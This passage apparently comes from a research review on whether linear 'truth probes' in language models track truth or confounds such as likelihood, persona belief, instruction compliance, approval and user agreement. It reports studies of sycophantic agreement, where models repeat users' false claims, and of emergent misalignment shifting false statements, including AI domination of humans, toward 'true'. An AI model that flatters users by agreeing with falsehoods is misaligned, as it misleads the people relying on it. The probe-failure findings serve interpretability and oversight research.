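Vicidomini repeated the test in the small Qwen model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, their polarity-sensitive part must be about one and a half times as long as their general part, which is why the first direction's ranking reversed on negated statements. Vicidomini also extracted the main direction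 in which true and false versions of the same statements differed, using a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs without polarity labels. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the misleading, polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) varies the country and the presence of "not" in statements about cities. In a Llama-2 model, it identifies three orthogonal directions, which track whether the statement is true, whether it would be true with any "not" removed, and whether it contains a "not". Part of the earlier confusion came from the word "polarity", which can refer to either of the last two.

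Later work has also shown that the two-dimensional structure changes across layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction accounts for in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% and the general one for about 9%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. So the two-dimensional subspace seems to be a stage in the model's processing of a sentence, and researchers who study only one layer could easily mistake it for the final arrangement.

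Model size also matters. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight models. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with models of intermediate ability in between. They count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard because 0.5 is chance level. Still, four quite different kinds of probe gave similar results in the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the language models rather than the probes.

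Larger models represent truth separately from a feature that was once mistaken for it, at least in some layers, which is encouraging for moral probing. But researchers noticed the problem with negation because adding "not" reverses the link between truth and the misleading feature, which made the probes fail badly. The moral test sets preserve the link between truth and approval, so a probe that read approval would appear to succeed on them.

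### Why training might tie truth to approval

The two-direction model assumes that a language model represents approval and that approval correlates with truth. The way language models learn from text gives some reason to expect both.

Internet text contains many unlabeled falsehoods. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models handle this by learning what kind of speaker produced a text. Health agencies, encyclopedias and serious newspapers tend to be right, and they share other features, such as a formal style. A model that groups these sources together has a representation of a truthful speaker, which it can use even on topics where it has little direct evidence.

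Joshi and colleagues studied a model's answers to questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions. A linear probe that read only the question, before the model had written any answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 0.65 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number; 1 is perfect). Further training on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, as scored by an automatic judge, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help.

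Joshi and colleagues then trained small models on artificial arithmetic, in which invented speakers write equations and each operator has a right and a wrong meaning. In one version, two of the speakers are usually right about every operator and the other two are usually wrong. In the other, each speaker is right about a different set of operators. Their probes predicted truthful answers on unfamiliar operators much better in the first version. On this account, truth is linked across topics because the same speakers tend to be right about many things.

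If models represent truth as what a reliable speaker would write, moral claims could easily end up in the same representation. People who are right about vaccines probably also condemn cruelty and theft, in text that most readers would approve of, while a conspiracy website may combine false claims with contempt for some group of people. A truth direction learned this way would score accepted moral claims high even if the model didn't treat them as facts. This extension to morals is speculative, because Joshi and colleagues studied factual questions and arithmetic. They also leave open whether the model's representation of a truthful speaker captures truth itself or only the surface features of truthful text.

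The small model of Ravfogel and colleagues raises a different concern, because it has no surface features to learn from. Each fact in its training data links a subject to an attribute, such as a country to its capital, and the facts come in pairs that are either both right or both random. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, telling them apart saves the model one bit in predicting the second attribute, the largest possible saving. If 99% of pairs are right, it saves only 0.08 bits, and the truth direction still appears but takes longer. Real text has a weak version of the same pattern. In almost 3,000 news articles, about 2% of the reported events had not happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict.

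The paper also explains how the small model computes the signal. After reading a subject, the model predicts the attribute. When the actual attribute arrives, the model in effect subtracts one from the other. If they match, they cancel and leave a short vector, and if they don't, the vector is longer. The next step rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges what remains of the short one and makes the model's next prediction more confident. This turns the difference in length into a difference in direction, which a linear probe can read.

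In Ravfogel and colleagues' small model, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. The mechanism detects, by subtraction, whether the text matches what the model has learned to expect, so it isn't specific to facts. After "Stealing from the poor is", a model trained on ordinary text presumably expects something like "wrong", and the same subtraction could mark the moral claim as a match. The judgment people usually write about stealing is also the one they approve of, so a match would also indicate approval. Larger models are far more complicated, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route among others. They did find in Llama-3-8B that placing two false sentences before a factual one made the correct completion about 4.5 times less probable than placing two true sentences there.

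*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly tests whether learning from text favours truth over a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size gave it between 43% and 49%, mostly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter. With one false rule of a different design, the correct solution received 56%, so models do favour truth over some consistent falsehoods. These were small models trained on mathematics, but if the results carry over, moral opinion,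 which is usually repeated and fairly coherent, would leave much the same trace in a model as fact.

A model may also represent both truth and what sounds true, and switch between them during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the same models saved at many points in training. They showed each version some obviously true and false claims with labels, then asked it to label surprising ones, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Some versions followed the truth and others followed what sounded true, and the switching continued late in training. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the model, and that the most recent training data determine which one prevails. If so, probing the same model at different stages of training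 could lead to different conclusions about what its truth direction tracks.

Human ratings add a second source of pressure. In post-training, raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that accept the premise of their question, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives when a particular bias in the raters makes the learned reward favour agreement over correctness. Raters also tend to mark down offensive answers, so the same process could link what the model treats as a good answer to what people approve of.

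Some evidence suggests that this second source is not the main one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that their truthfulness directions were highly similar, while their directions for refusing a request differed. If truth and approval are linked, much of the link probably existed before any human rated an answer. But even highly similar probes can perform very differently on moral claims. In the two-direction model, suppose that a base model's probe points exactly along t, and that post-training tilts it towards a until the cosine similarity between the old and new probes is 0.9. The probe's AUROC on the moral claims would rise from 0.5 (chance) to 0.89.

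## Do truth probes follow what is likely, widely believed or expected?

The two-direction model shows how a probe could come to follow something other than truth, but only experiments can show whether real probes do. Researchers test probes on statements that would be ranked in opposite orders by truth and by a suspected substitute, because a probe that follows the substitute ranks them backwards.

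### Probable text and prominent features

Language models learn to assign probabilities to text, which makes probability an obvious substitute for truth. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of their own statements and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model assigned to them. It was 0.85 for the plain city statements and 0.95 for the plain Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, after the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability of any country to France, which makes the sentence false.

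They also built a dataset of 10,000 pieces of text that contains no facts. Each piece ends with either the token that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model ranked as most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. A probe trained to tell these endings apart detects only likelihood. It sorted the plain Spanish translations accurately, but it did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable. The truth probes worked on both kinds of set, so they had found something other than how likely the text was.

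Steering gave a less clear result. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from the likelihood data moved false Spanish translations 0.70 of the way to the label TRUE, compared with 0.85 for the best truth direction. Much of this effect may arise because truth and probability are most closely correlated in the Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark list the effect among their unanswered questions.

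Likelihood is an even bigger problem for methods that learn without labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which Sadiekh and colleagues used. This method requires the scores of a statement's "Yes" and "No" copies to add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features satisfy this requirement. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" copy 1 and the "No" copy 0 if the statement mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. This probe would meet the training goal exactly as well as a perfect truth probe.

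The feature the method finds therefore depends on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues found that its classifiers predicted some other prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge. They expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty, for example in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Models represent both what is true in a story and what a character believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested this on short stories in which a character may be mistaken, using linear probes on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Many heads mainly encoded the all-knowing view of events, while a distinct group also encoded the character's belief. A probe could therefore detect "true according to somebody in the text" and look like a truth probe whenever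 that person is right.

### Three tests on chat models

The September 2026 study by von Klinski and colleagues is the most thorough test of these possibilities. They evaluated nine probes from earlier work, counting two versions of the plain truth probe, on three chat models. They treated a statement as true if it agreed with what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. They checked consistency by sampling five answers to each question and discarded questions where the assistant got the facts wrong.

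They then built three small datasets in which truth runs against another property.

**Likelihood.** The model is given a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point. Each round contains a question and the correct assessment, and nearly all the earlier replies are wrong. In round 17, the question is whether 11 is a prime number, and after so many rewarded errors the model assigns "No" a higher probability than "Yes". Across the dataset, the wrong answer was more probable than the right one in every pair, with average log probabilities of −0.001 and −4.383, or nearly 100% and roughly 1%.

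**Persona belief.** The system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true reply gives 42 and the false one gives 13, so a probe that follows Nora's belief instead of the truth will score 13 higher.

In one compliance example, the system prompt requires a single integer in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false reply, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the bracket shape alone doesn't show whether a reply is true or follows the rule.

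The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means that the probe almost always scores false answers above true ones. The last row shows a new probe that the researchers built in response to the others' failures.

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
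| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive or to be honest | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Factual statements plus answers that defy an instruction (new) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

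The plain truth probe does well on likelihood, consistent with Marks and Tegmark's earlier result. However, the quiz is easy in one respect, because each round prints the correct assessment and a probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply matches a word a few tokens earlier. On persona belief, the probe does only slightly better than guessing.

Its AUROC on compliance was 0.07, meaning that it ranked the wrong answer in the right format above the right answer in the wrong format about 93% of the time. Eight of the nine earlier probes also scored below 0.5 on this test. The exception, which contrasted "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.00 on persona belief.

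It is odd that the plain truth probe follows compliance at all, because its training statements come without instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the link lies in the model. Post-training teaches a chat model to be honest, so a false statement violates what the model should do, and the activations may partly represent it as a violation. In terms of the two-direction model, truth and compliance would then overlap in the chat model itself. A direction that reflects this overlap would track whether a reply is as it should be, including whether it is true, whether it follows instructions and possibly whether it is morally acceptable.

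A reaction to an out-of-place symbol doesn't seem to explain the plain probe's low score. The probe reads the last token of the reply, which in this test is usually the bracket that breaks the rule. But a version that read the marker at the end of the assistant's turn, which is the same in every example, still scored only 0.16.

### Training on answers that defy an instruction

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on different data. The researchers combined plain and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements with what they call forced-opposite questions. In one example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both possible answers, and "Yes" is labelled "true" although it disobeys the instruction. The model gave more than 99% of the probability to the obedient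 wrong answer, so in these examples the true answer is unlikely as well as disobedient.

A third of the data was enough, and the two-direction model helps to explain why. Suppose compliance replaces approval in the model, always matching truth in the plain and negated statements and always opposing it in the forced answers. Compliance then matches truth in two thirds of the data (p = 2/3), and the difference-in-means direction still gives it a third of the weight of truth. The variance-corrected probe, which logistic regression approximates with plenty of data, gives it only 0.07 times the weight of truth.

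Perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since the training data were built to remove those two confounds. The improvement on persona belief is more informative, because no training example involved a character with private opinions. The probe also did well on a much larger role-play dataset, in which the models answered 1,486 factual questions both as the ordinary assistant and as people with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer or a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

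Most of the earlier probes separated these true and false replies reasonably well, but the system prompt alone was enough to tell them apart, because every false reply followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both replies after the same persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, while the new probe stayed at 0.98. When they placed both replies after the assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.99, so the unusual pairing of prompt and reply did not cause the drop by itself. The probe's score depended on whether the prompt made the true reply the expected one.

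The new probe has weaknesses too, and on every model it scored lowest for fictional characters. For the Harry Potter wizard, under the persona prompt, it reached 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Google's Gemma 3. This may be because the training text describes these invented worlds at length and consistently. Claims about them are false but often repeated, so they are the closest the study comes to testing whether the probe follows what is commonly asserted.

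Results on Gemma 4 suggest that there are more confounds to find. On that model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.17 on role-play with a shared persona prompt. The three properties, at least in the form tested, therefore don't explain that failure. The plain truth probe also failed differently on Gemma 4, scoring 0.59 on likelihood, 0.001 on persona belief and 0.51 on compliance. The same training statements produced a probe that mostly followed a character's belief in Gemma 4 but mostly followed compliance in another model, so a confound ruled out in one model may still affect the next.

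### Familiar claims and widely believed ones

None of these tests separates truth from what people widely believe. Hardly anyone thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 or that 11 is not prime, and the role-play questions were kept only if the assistant's default answer was factually correct. A direct test would need popular misconceptions that the model can identify as false. Wen and colleagues came close to such a test by using surprising truths, but they tested the models' answers rather than a truth probe.

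Two studies do bear on a related property, how familiar a claim is. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some are fictional, such as one that places the cartoon town of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others are invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Across 21 open models, the invented statements were the least familiar, judging by the probabilities the models gave their words.

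For each model, the researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabeled one group of these in-between statements as true and retrained the probe. The boundary around true statements moved only slightly. The median share of originally accepted true statements that the retrained probe rejected was below 2% for cities, below 4% for medical treatments and below 8% for word definitions.

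The models' answers were much less stable. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the same in-between statements in the prompt and then asked about true ones. After statements about invented cities, the median model stopped accepting slightly more than half of the true city statements it had accepted before. After statements about fictional cities, the figure was 27%, or 17% when those statements were correct within their stories. The internal boundary seems fairly firm by comparison, but some of this stability comes from the method, because a linear probe with thousands of weights can often fit a relabelled group without changing how it classifies the rest.

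The study raises the question of where a probe places moral claims, which may be neither true nor false. A probe trained only on true and false statements has no third category, so it places every moral claim on the same scale, even if the model represents moral claims as a separate kind of statement.

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on claims that are plainly true or false but unlikely to have been written down, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes separated true from false almost perfectly when the list had two cities. Performance dropped sharply with three or more, and with five it was about 0.75 even for a probe trained on such statements. A probe trained on the two-city version scored about 0.6 on the five-city one. Performance also declined in arithmetic, where a probe trained on two-step sums scored about 0.65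 on three-step ones.

They attribute the failures to the model's need to compute and store intermediate results. The failures are also consistent with a direction that marks agreement with remembered text. Marks and Tegmark raised this possibility when they suggested that some models may represent "accurate factual recall" in place of truth. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model with 8 billion parameters may not have computed the count by the time it reaches the full stop.

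The difference would matter for moral claims, because a model could recall that "stealing from the poor is wrong" but would have to work out a case with several competing considerations. A probe that depends on recall could sort familiar verdicts perfectly and still fail on hard cases. Nearly all the short scenarios in ETHICS are of the familiar kind.

### How context moves the scores

The text before a sentence can change the sentence's score on a truth direction. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this change is justified. Their examples include school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. Before the proposed answer, they inserted relevant premises, such as that New York lies in the northern hemisphere.

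Researchers trained a logistic regression probe on answers without premises, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The average probability it gave that an answer was true was 0.50 when the answer stood alone, 0.78 when the premises supported it and 0.24 when they contradicted it. These shifts are sensible, but replacing the premises with random characters moved the score about as far on average, and unrelated premises moved it 0.9 times as far. Training on examples that included premises reduced the shifts from random characters and unrelated premises to roughly half the size of the shift from relevant premises.

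Calling a supporting premise incorrect should lower the probability of the answer or leave it unchanged, but it raised the average from 0.50 to 0.59. The model may have relied on what it had learned about the premise in training instead of on the denial. In an instruction-tuned version of another model, OLMo, the scores in later layers depended more on what the text asserted, so post-training may make a model more likely to treat its context as true.

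Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of the premises along the truth direction in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Making an affirmed premise look less true lowered the probability of the answers that premise supported by up to about ten percentage points. The effect is modest, but it shows that the direction plays some part in how the model gets from one statement to the next and is not merely a by-product of truth.

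The wording of a request also affects truth probes. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" The truth directions from the two formats had low cosine similarity, and in many layers, probes trained on bare statements were less accurate on statements that followed the question. But adding the question let probes trained on arithmetic transfer almost perfectly to simple facts. Context is harder to remove from a moral scenario, because the description of an act often includes reasons, excuses and other people's reactions, any of which could shift the probe's score.

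### Many topics, or cases that conflict

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026), by Mendozza and Søgaard, reports more favourable results than the failures above. They applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements to probes on whole layers and on single attention heads. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains, but coherence was only moderate. Probes on single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can hold belief-like attitudes on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

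We would expect consistent directions across domains if models had a general representation of truth, but also if every domain shared the same confound. If true statements about geography, medicine and history are all more probable, more widely believed and more acceptable from an assistant than false ones, adding topics will make the probe more consistent without helping it separate truth from these other properties.

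Von Klinski and colleagues tested their method by removing parts of it one at a time. Dropping the chemical elements as a topic left the scores essentially unchanged, with 0.981 on role-play instead of 0.980. Removing the forced-opposite questions, a few examples in which truth and obedience conflicted, lowered the compliance score from 1.00 to 0.11, so those examples had changed what the probe measured. Training on statements and their negations had helped Marks and Tegmark for the same reason, since negated sentences reverse the link between truth and probability.

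### From factual claims to moral ones

All of these tests used checkable claims and none scored a moral claim, so they do not show that likelihood or compliance explains the transfer Ying and colleagues found between facts and morals. But they do make it unsafe to assume that a direction derived from factual statements measures only truth, especially as both studies used Llama 3.3 70B.

Compliance is the most worrying of the three properties here. Post-training would lead an assistant to reply "This is wrong." to a user who describes kicking a dog, so a probe that tracked whether a reply is what the assistant is supposed to say would classify Ying and colleagues' ethical examples well. However, when Ying and colleagues asked the model to play a dishonest person, the false replies were the obedient ones, and a probe that tracked compliance would have scored them well above the true ones. Their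 probes hardly separated the two. They used a later layer than von Klinski and colleagues and averaged over the whole reply, so they may have found a different direction.

The new tests' definition of truth is also harder to apply to moral questions. For a factual question, the researchers could ask the assistant for its default answer and check it against the facts. The assistant's default answer to a moral question is also easy to collect, but it can only be checked against other people's judgment. If a probe recovered the assistant's default moral view under role-play, that would show the view is stable, but the view could still reflect what people approve of.

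The remedy partly carries over to moral probing. Researchers could instruct a model to reply "This is not wrong." about every act, and label the replies by the raters' verdicts. A probe trained on these examples could no longer succeed by following obedience or likelihood, but it could still succeed by following approval, because its labels would come from the raters.

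## Do models represent agreeing with someone separately from judging a claim true?

When an assistant repeats a user's claim, it agrees with the user and also asserts something true or false. If most users in a dataset are right, agreement and truth usually coincide, so a probe trained on the assistant's replies could be detecting either. Separating them requires cases in which the assistant repeats a false claim or contradicts a true one.

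### True and false agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built such cases from arithmetic problems and simple facts. The user states a belief about, for example, the value of 18 − 12, and the assistant answers.

| User's value for 18 − 12 | Assistant's value | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
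| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

The researchers used only questions that the model could answer without help. Under a neutral prompt, the right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and come up in at least 80% of 50 attempts. Some replies also contained extravagant praise, such as calling the user brilliant. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the end of one kind of reply and subtracted the average for all the others. This gave difference-in-means directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise.

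In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity began to fall around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both. Four other models showed the same pattern. In layers 5 to 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions distinguished agreement from disagreement in over 99% of replies, but distinguished genuine from sycophantic agreement only 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In layers 65 to 80, they distinguished the two kinds of agreement 93% of the time.

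Genuine and sycophantic agreement differ, by construction, only in whether the repeated claim is true. One signal for truth and one for agreement are therefore enough to explain the pattern. Let U be 1 when the reply agrees with the user and −1 when it doesn't, and let u be the direction for agreement. In the style of the two-direction model,

h = T·t + U·u + noise

If the four kinds of reply are equally common, replies that show sycophantic agreement average u − t and the other three kinds together average (t − u)/3. Subtracting gives a direction proportional to u − t. The same steps for genuine agreement give u + t. When t and u are at right angles, the cosine similarity between these two directions is

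(|u|² − |t|²) / (|u|² + |t|²)

A cosine of 0.99 then means that the truth signal is about 7% as long as the agreement signal, and a cosine of 0.07 means about 93%. These percentages are rough because the published cosines compare the main directions across nine datasets. But they suggest that the model represents agreement first, and that the truth signal becomes nearly as long by the middle layers.

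Suppose agreement accompanies truth in a share p of the examples used to train a truth probe. A difference-in-means probe contains as much agreement as truth once 2p − 1 equals the length of the truth signal divided by the length of the agreement signal. That happens when p reaches 54% in the early layers and 97% at layer 25.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the models. Adding the sycophantic direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by 1.0. Subtracting the genuine agreement direction suppressed genuine agreement and left sycophantic agreement almost unchanged. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are functionally separate, and the results do show that one can change without the other. But two signals, one for agreeing with the user (u)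 and one for truth (t), would produce the same result. Steering along u − t pushes the model towards agreeing and towards saying something false. Both pushes favour repeating the user's claim when it is wrong, but they roughly cancel when it is right.

The experiment gives good evidence that models separate truth from agreement on simple factual questions, at least from the middle layers on. It is less clear that the second signal is truth. The model could already answer every question correctly, so each false reply also differed from the answer the model would have given. A direction that tracked this difference would look the same as a truth direction here.

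### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced the two signals through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model. They used science questions that the model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong option. At each layer in turn, they replaced the last-token activation from the prompt with the user's opinion with the one from the neutral prompt, which had no opinion. This began to restore the original answer from around layer 12, although the model's choice of answer became readable only at layer 17. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, and the replacement then had almost no effect before layer 17.

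Between layers 12 and 16, the last token already encodes the user's opinion, but the model's answer is not yet fixed. A small set of attention heads brings the opinion to that token. Probes on these heads could decode the option the user preferred but could barely decode the correct one. Disabling the heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely changed accuracy on neutral questions. Later heads encoded whichever answer the model was about to give, right or wrong. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer.

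Removing the opinion reduces sycophantic agreement, but silencing another set of heads increases it. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Pandey disabled heads that carry a signal for "this statement is wrong", and the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81% while accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 70%. One would expect these opposite effects if two separate signals compete to determine the answer.

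Sycophantic agreement can also fall sharply with little change in the underlying signals. Pandey found that it fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B, which differs only in post-training. Of the top 72 heads, the number shared between sycophancy and judging statements false fell only from 57 to 51. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that a small Llama model abandoned correct answers under challenge 51.7% of the time. Steering a few heads cut this to 25.0%, with almost no effect on the model's first answers. The directions they used overlapped only a little with known truthfulness directions.

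All of these experiments have a right answer to compare against. Pandey found that the direction for agreement with contested opinions is nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, but this agreement still uses many of the same heads.

### Agreeing with both sides

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 25 topics, with the user taking each side in turn. The prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and say whether it agreed. On seven topics it usually agreed with both sides, for example that cats are better pets than dogs and the reverse. Average agreement on these topics was 93%. On settled facts such as the shape of the Earth, it mostly agreed with the true side and almost never with the false one.

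Buchan then subtracted the average layer-8 activation for agreement from the average for disagreement and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. Agreement on the two-sided topics fell by 89%, while agreement with true statements that had started at a similar level, 96%, fell by 14%. A random direction produced a gap of only 7.3 percentage points between the two groups. Buchan's direction affected more than sycophancy, since the model also became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round.

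The size of the gap could mean that steering affects the two kinds of agreement differently, as Buchan argues, but it could also reflect how strongly the model favored each answer before steering. A "yes" with a probability of 96% and one with a probability of 99.99% look nearly alike in 20 attempts, yet the same push could reverse the first while barely lowering the probability of the second. Measuring the change in log-odds instead of the agreement rate would separate these explanations.

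The geometry of the activations seems to support a difference in kind between the two groups. For each group, Buchan found the main directions along which the activations vary. The two sets of directions had an overlap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. Yet the steering direction lay about equally within both sets. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable in a model's activations even if steering cannot exploit it.

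The first half of this conclusion is shaky. The activations come from the last token before the reply, so repeated attempts at the same prompt should give nearly the same vector. That leaves about 14 distinct prompts on topics such as pets and seasons, and six on scientific and historical facts. The activations for these two groups could differ because of subject matter, even if the kind of agreement is the same.

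The prompt made a bigger difference than the geometry. With a neutral prompt, agreement on three of the two-sided topics dropped from 93% to 5%, and with a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment it dropped to 2%. Steering at half the original strength reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 97% under the casual prompt but from 100% to 70% under the neutral one. If friendliness and truth both make "yes" more likely, steering should reduce agreement with true statements less in the casual conversation, where both are present. Under the expert prompt, which lowered agreement on the two-sided topics even more than the neutral one, agreement with true statements fell only to 93%, so the wording probably also changes how much truth affects the answer.

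How readily the model agreed with both sides of a topic was a good predictor of the effect of steering, with a correlation of 0.84 on 12 new topics. Zoos were the one exception. The model agreed 73% of the time that zoos are unethical and should be closed, and 87% of the time that they are ethical and serve an important purpose. Buchan's formula predicted that steering would reduce agreement by 72 points, but the actual reduction was 24. Zoos were the only topic in the study with claims explicitly about whether something is ethical.

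Buchan suggests that the model may have a trained value stance that only resembles sycophancy. Under steering, its agreement with two claims about zoos held up much as its agreement with facts did, but the claims contradict each other, so the agreement can't have been following truth. Approval could explain both answers, since a person can approve of both concern for captive animals and conservation. The wording may also explain them, because each claim joins two statements and the model may have been agreeing with only one. A single topic is weak evidence, but it is a reason to run the same test on a hundred moral claims.

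### Endorsed by a persona

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) held truth fixed and varied whether a persona would endorse a claim. For each of 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, they generated 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. One statement Darwin would have believed was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

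In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained to separate false statements that a historical figure believed from other false statements was 95.2% accurate, so the model represents the difference. This probe's direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, well within the range expected of two random directions. Perpendicular probes can still rank statements alike, so the truth probe's scores are better evidence. They averaged +0.41 for true statements the figure would have accepted, −1.10 for the figure's false beliefs and −0.97 for the other false statements. On average, then, a figure's endorsement did not raise the truth score of false statements.

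This result is also evidence, though weaker, about common assertion. Many of the false beliefs were mainstream science in their day, but modern texts that mention the aether usually add that it does not exist.

Endorsement began to have some effect on the scores when a prompt told the model to be the persona. At layer 30, the scores of all types of statement fell, but those of the persona's false beliefs fell by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for other falsehoods. Training the model on 300 in-character answers per persona raised the scores of the false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. When challenged, the trained models maintained the beliefs only 14% of the time.

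### Praise for atrocities that moved towards "true"

Sturgeon and colleagues compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in many other areas. The harmful examples here were bad medical advice. They wrote 200 pairs of true and false statements for each of 12 categories, added a set of ordinary facts from earlier work, and measured how far the false statements moved towards "true" on the same 0-to-1 scale. The table shows nine categories.

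| False statements | Fact or evaluation? | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying atrocities, such as the Holocaust | Fact | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Praising leaders who committed them | Mostly evaluation | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Conspiracy theories | Fact | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Innate racial or sexual hierarchies | Fact | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Betraying friends or partners | Evaluation | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
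| AI systems dominating humans | Evaluation | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Simple moral claims, such as that torturing animals is acceptable | Evaluation | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Justifying violence | Mostly evaluation | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary facts, such as capital cities | Fact | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

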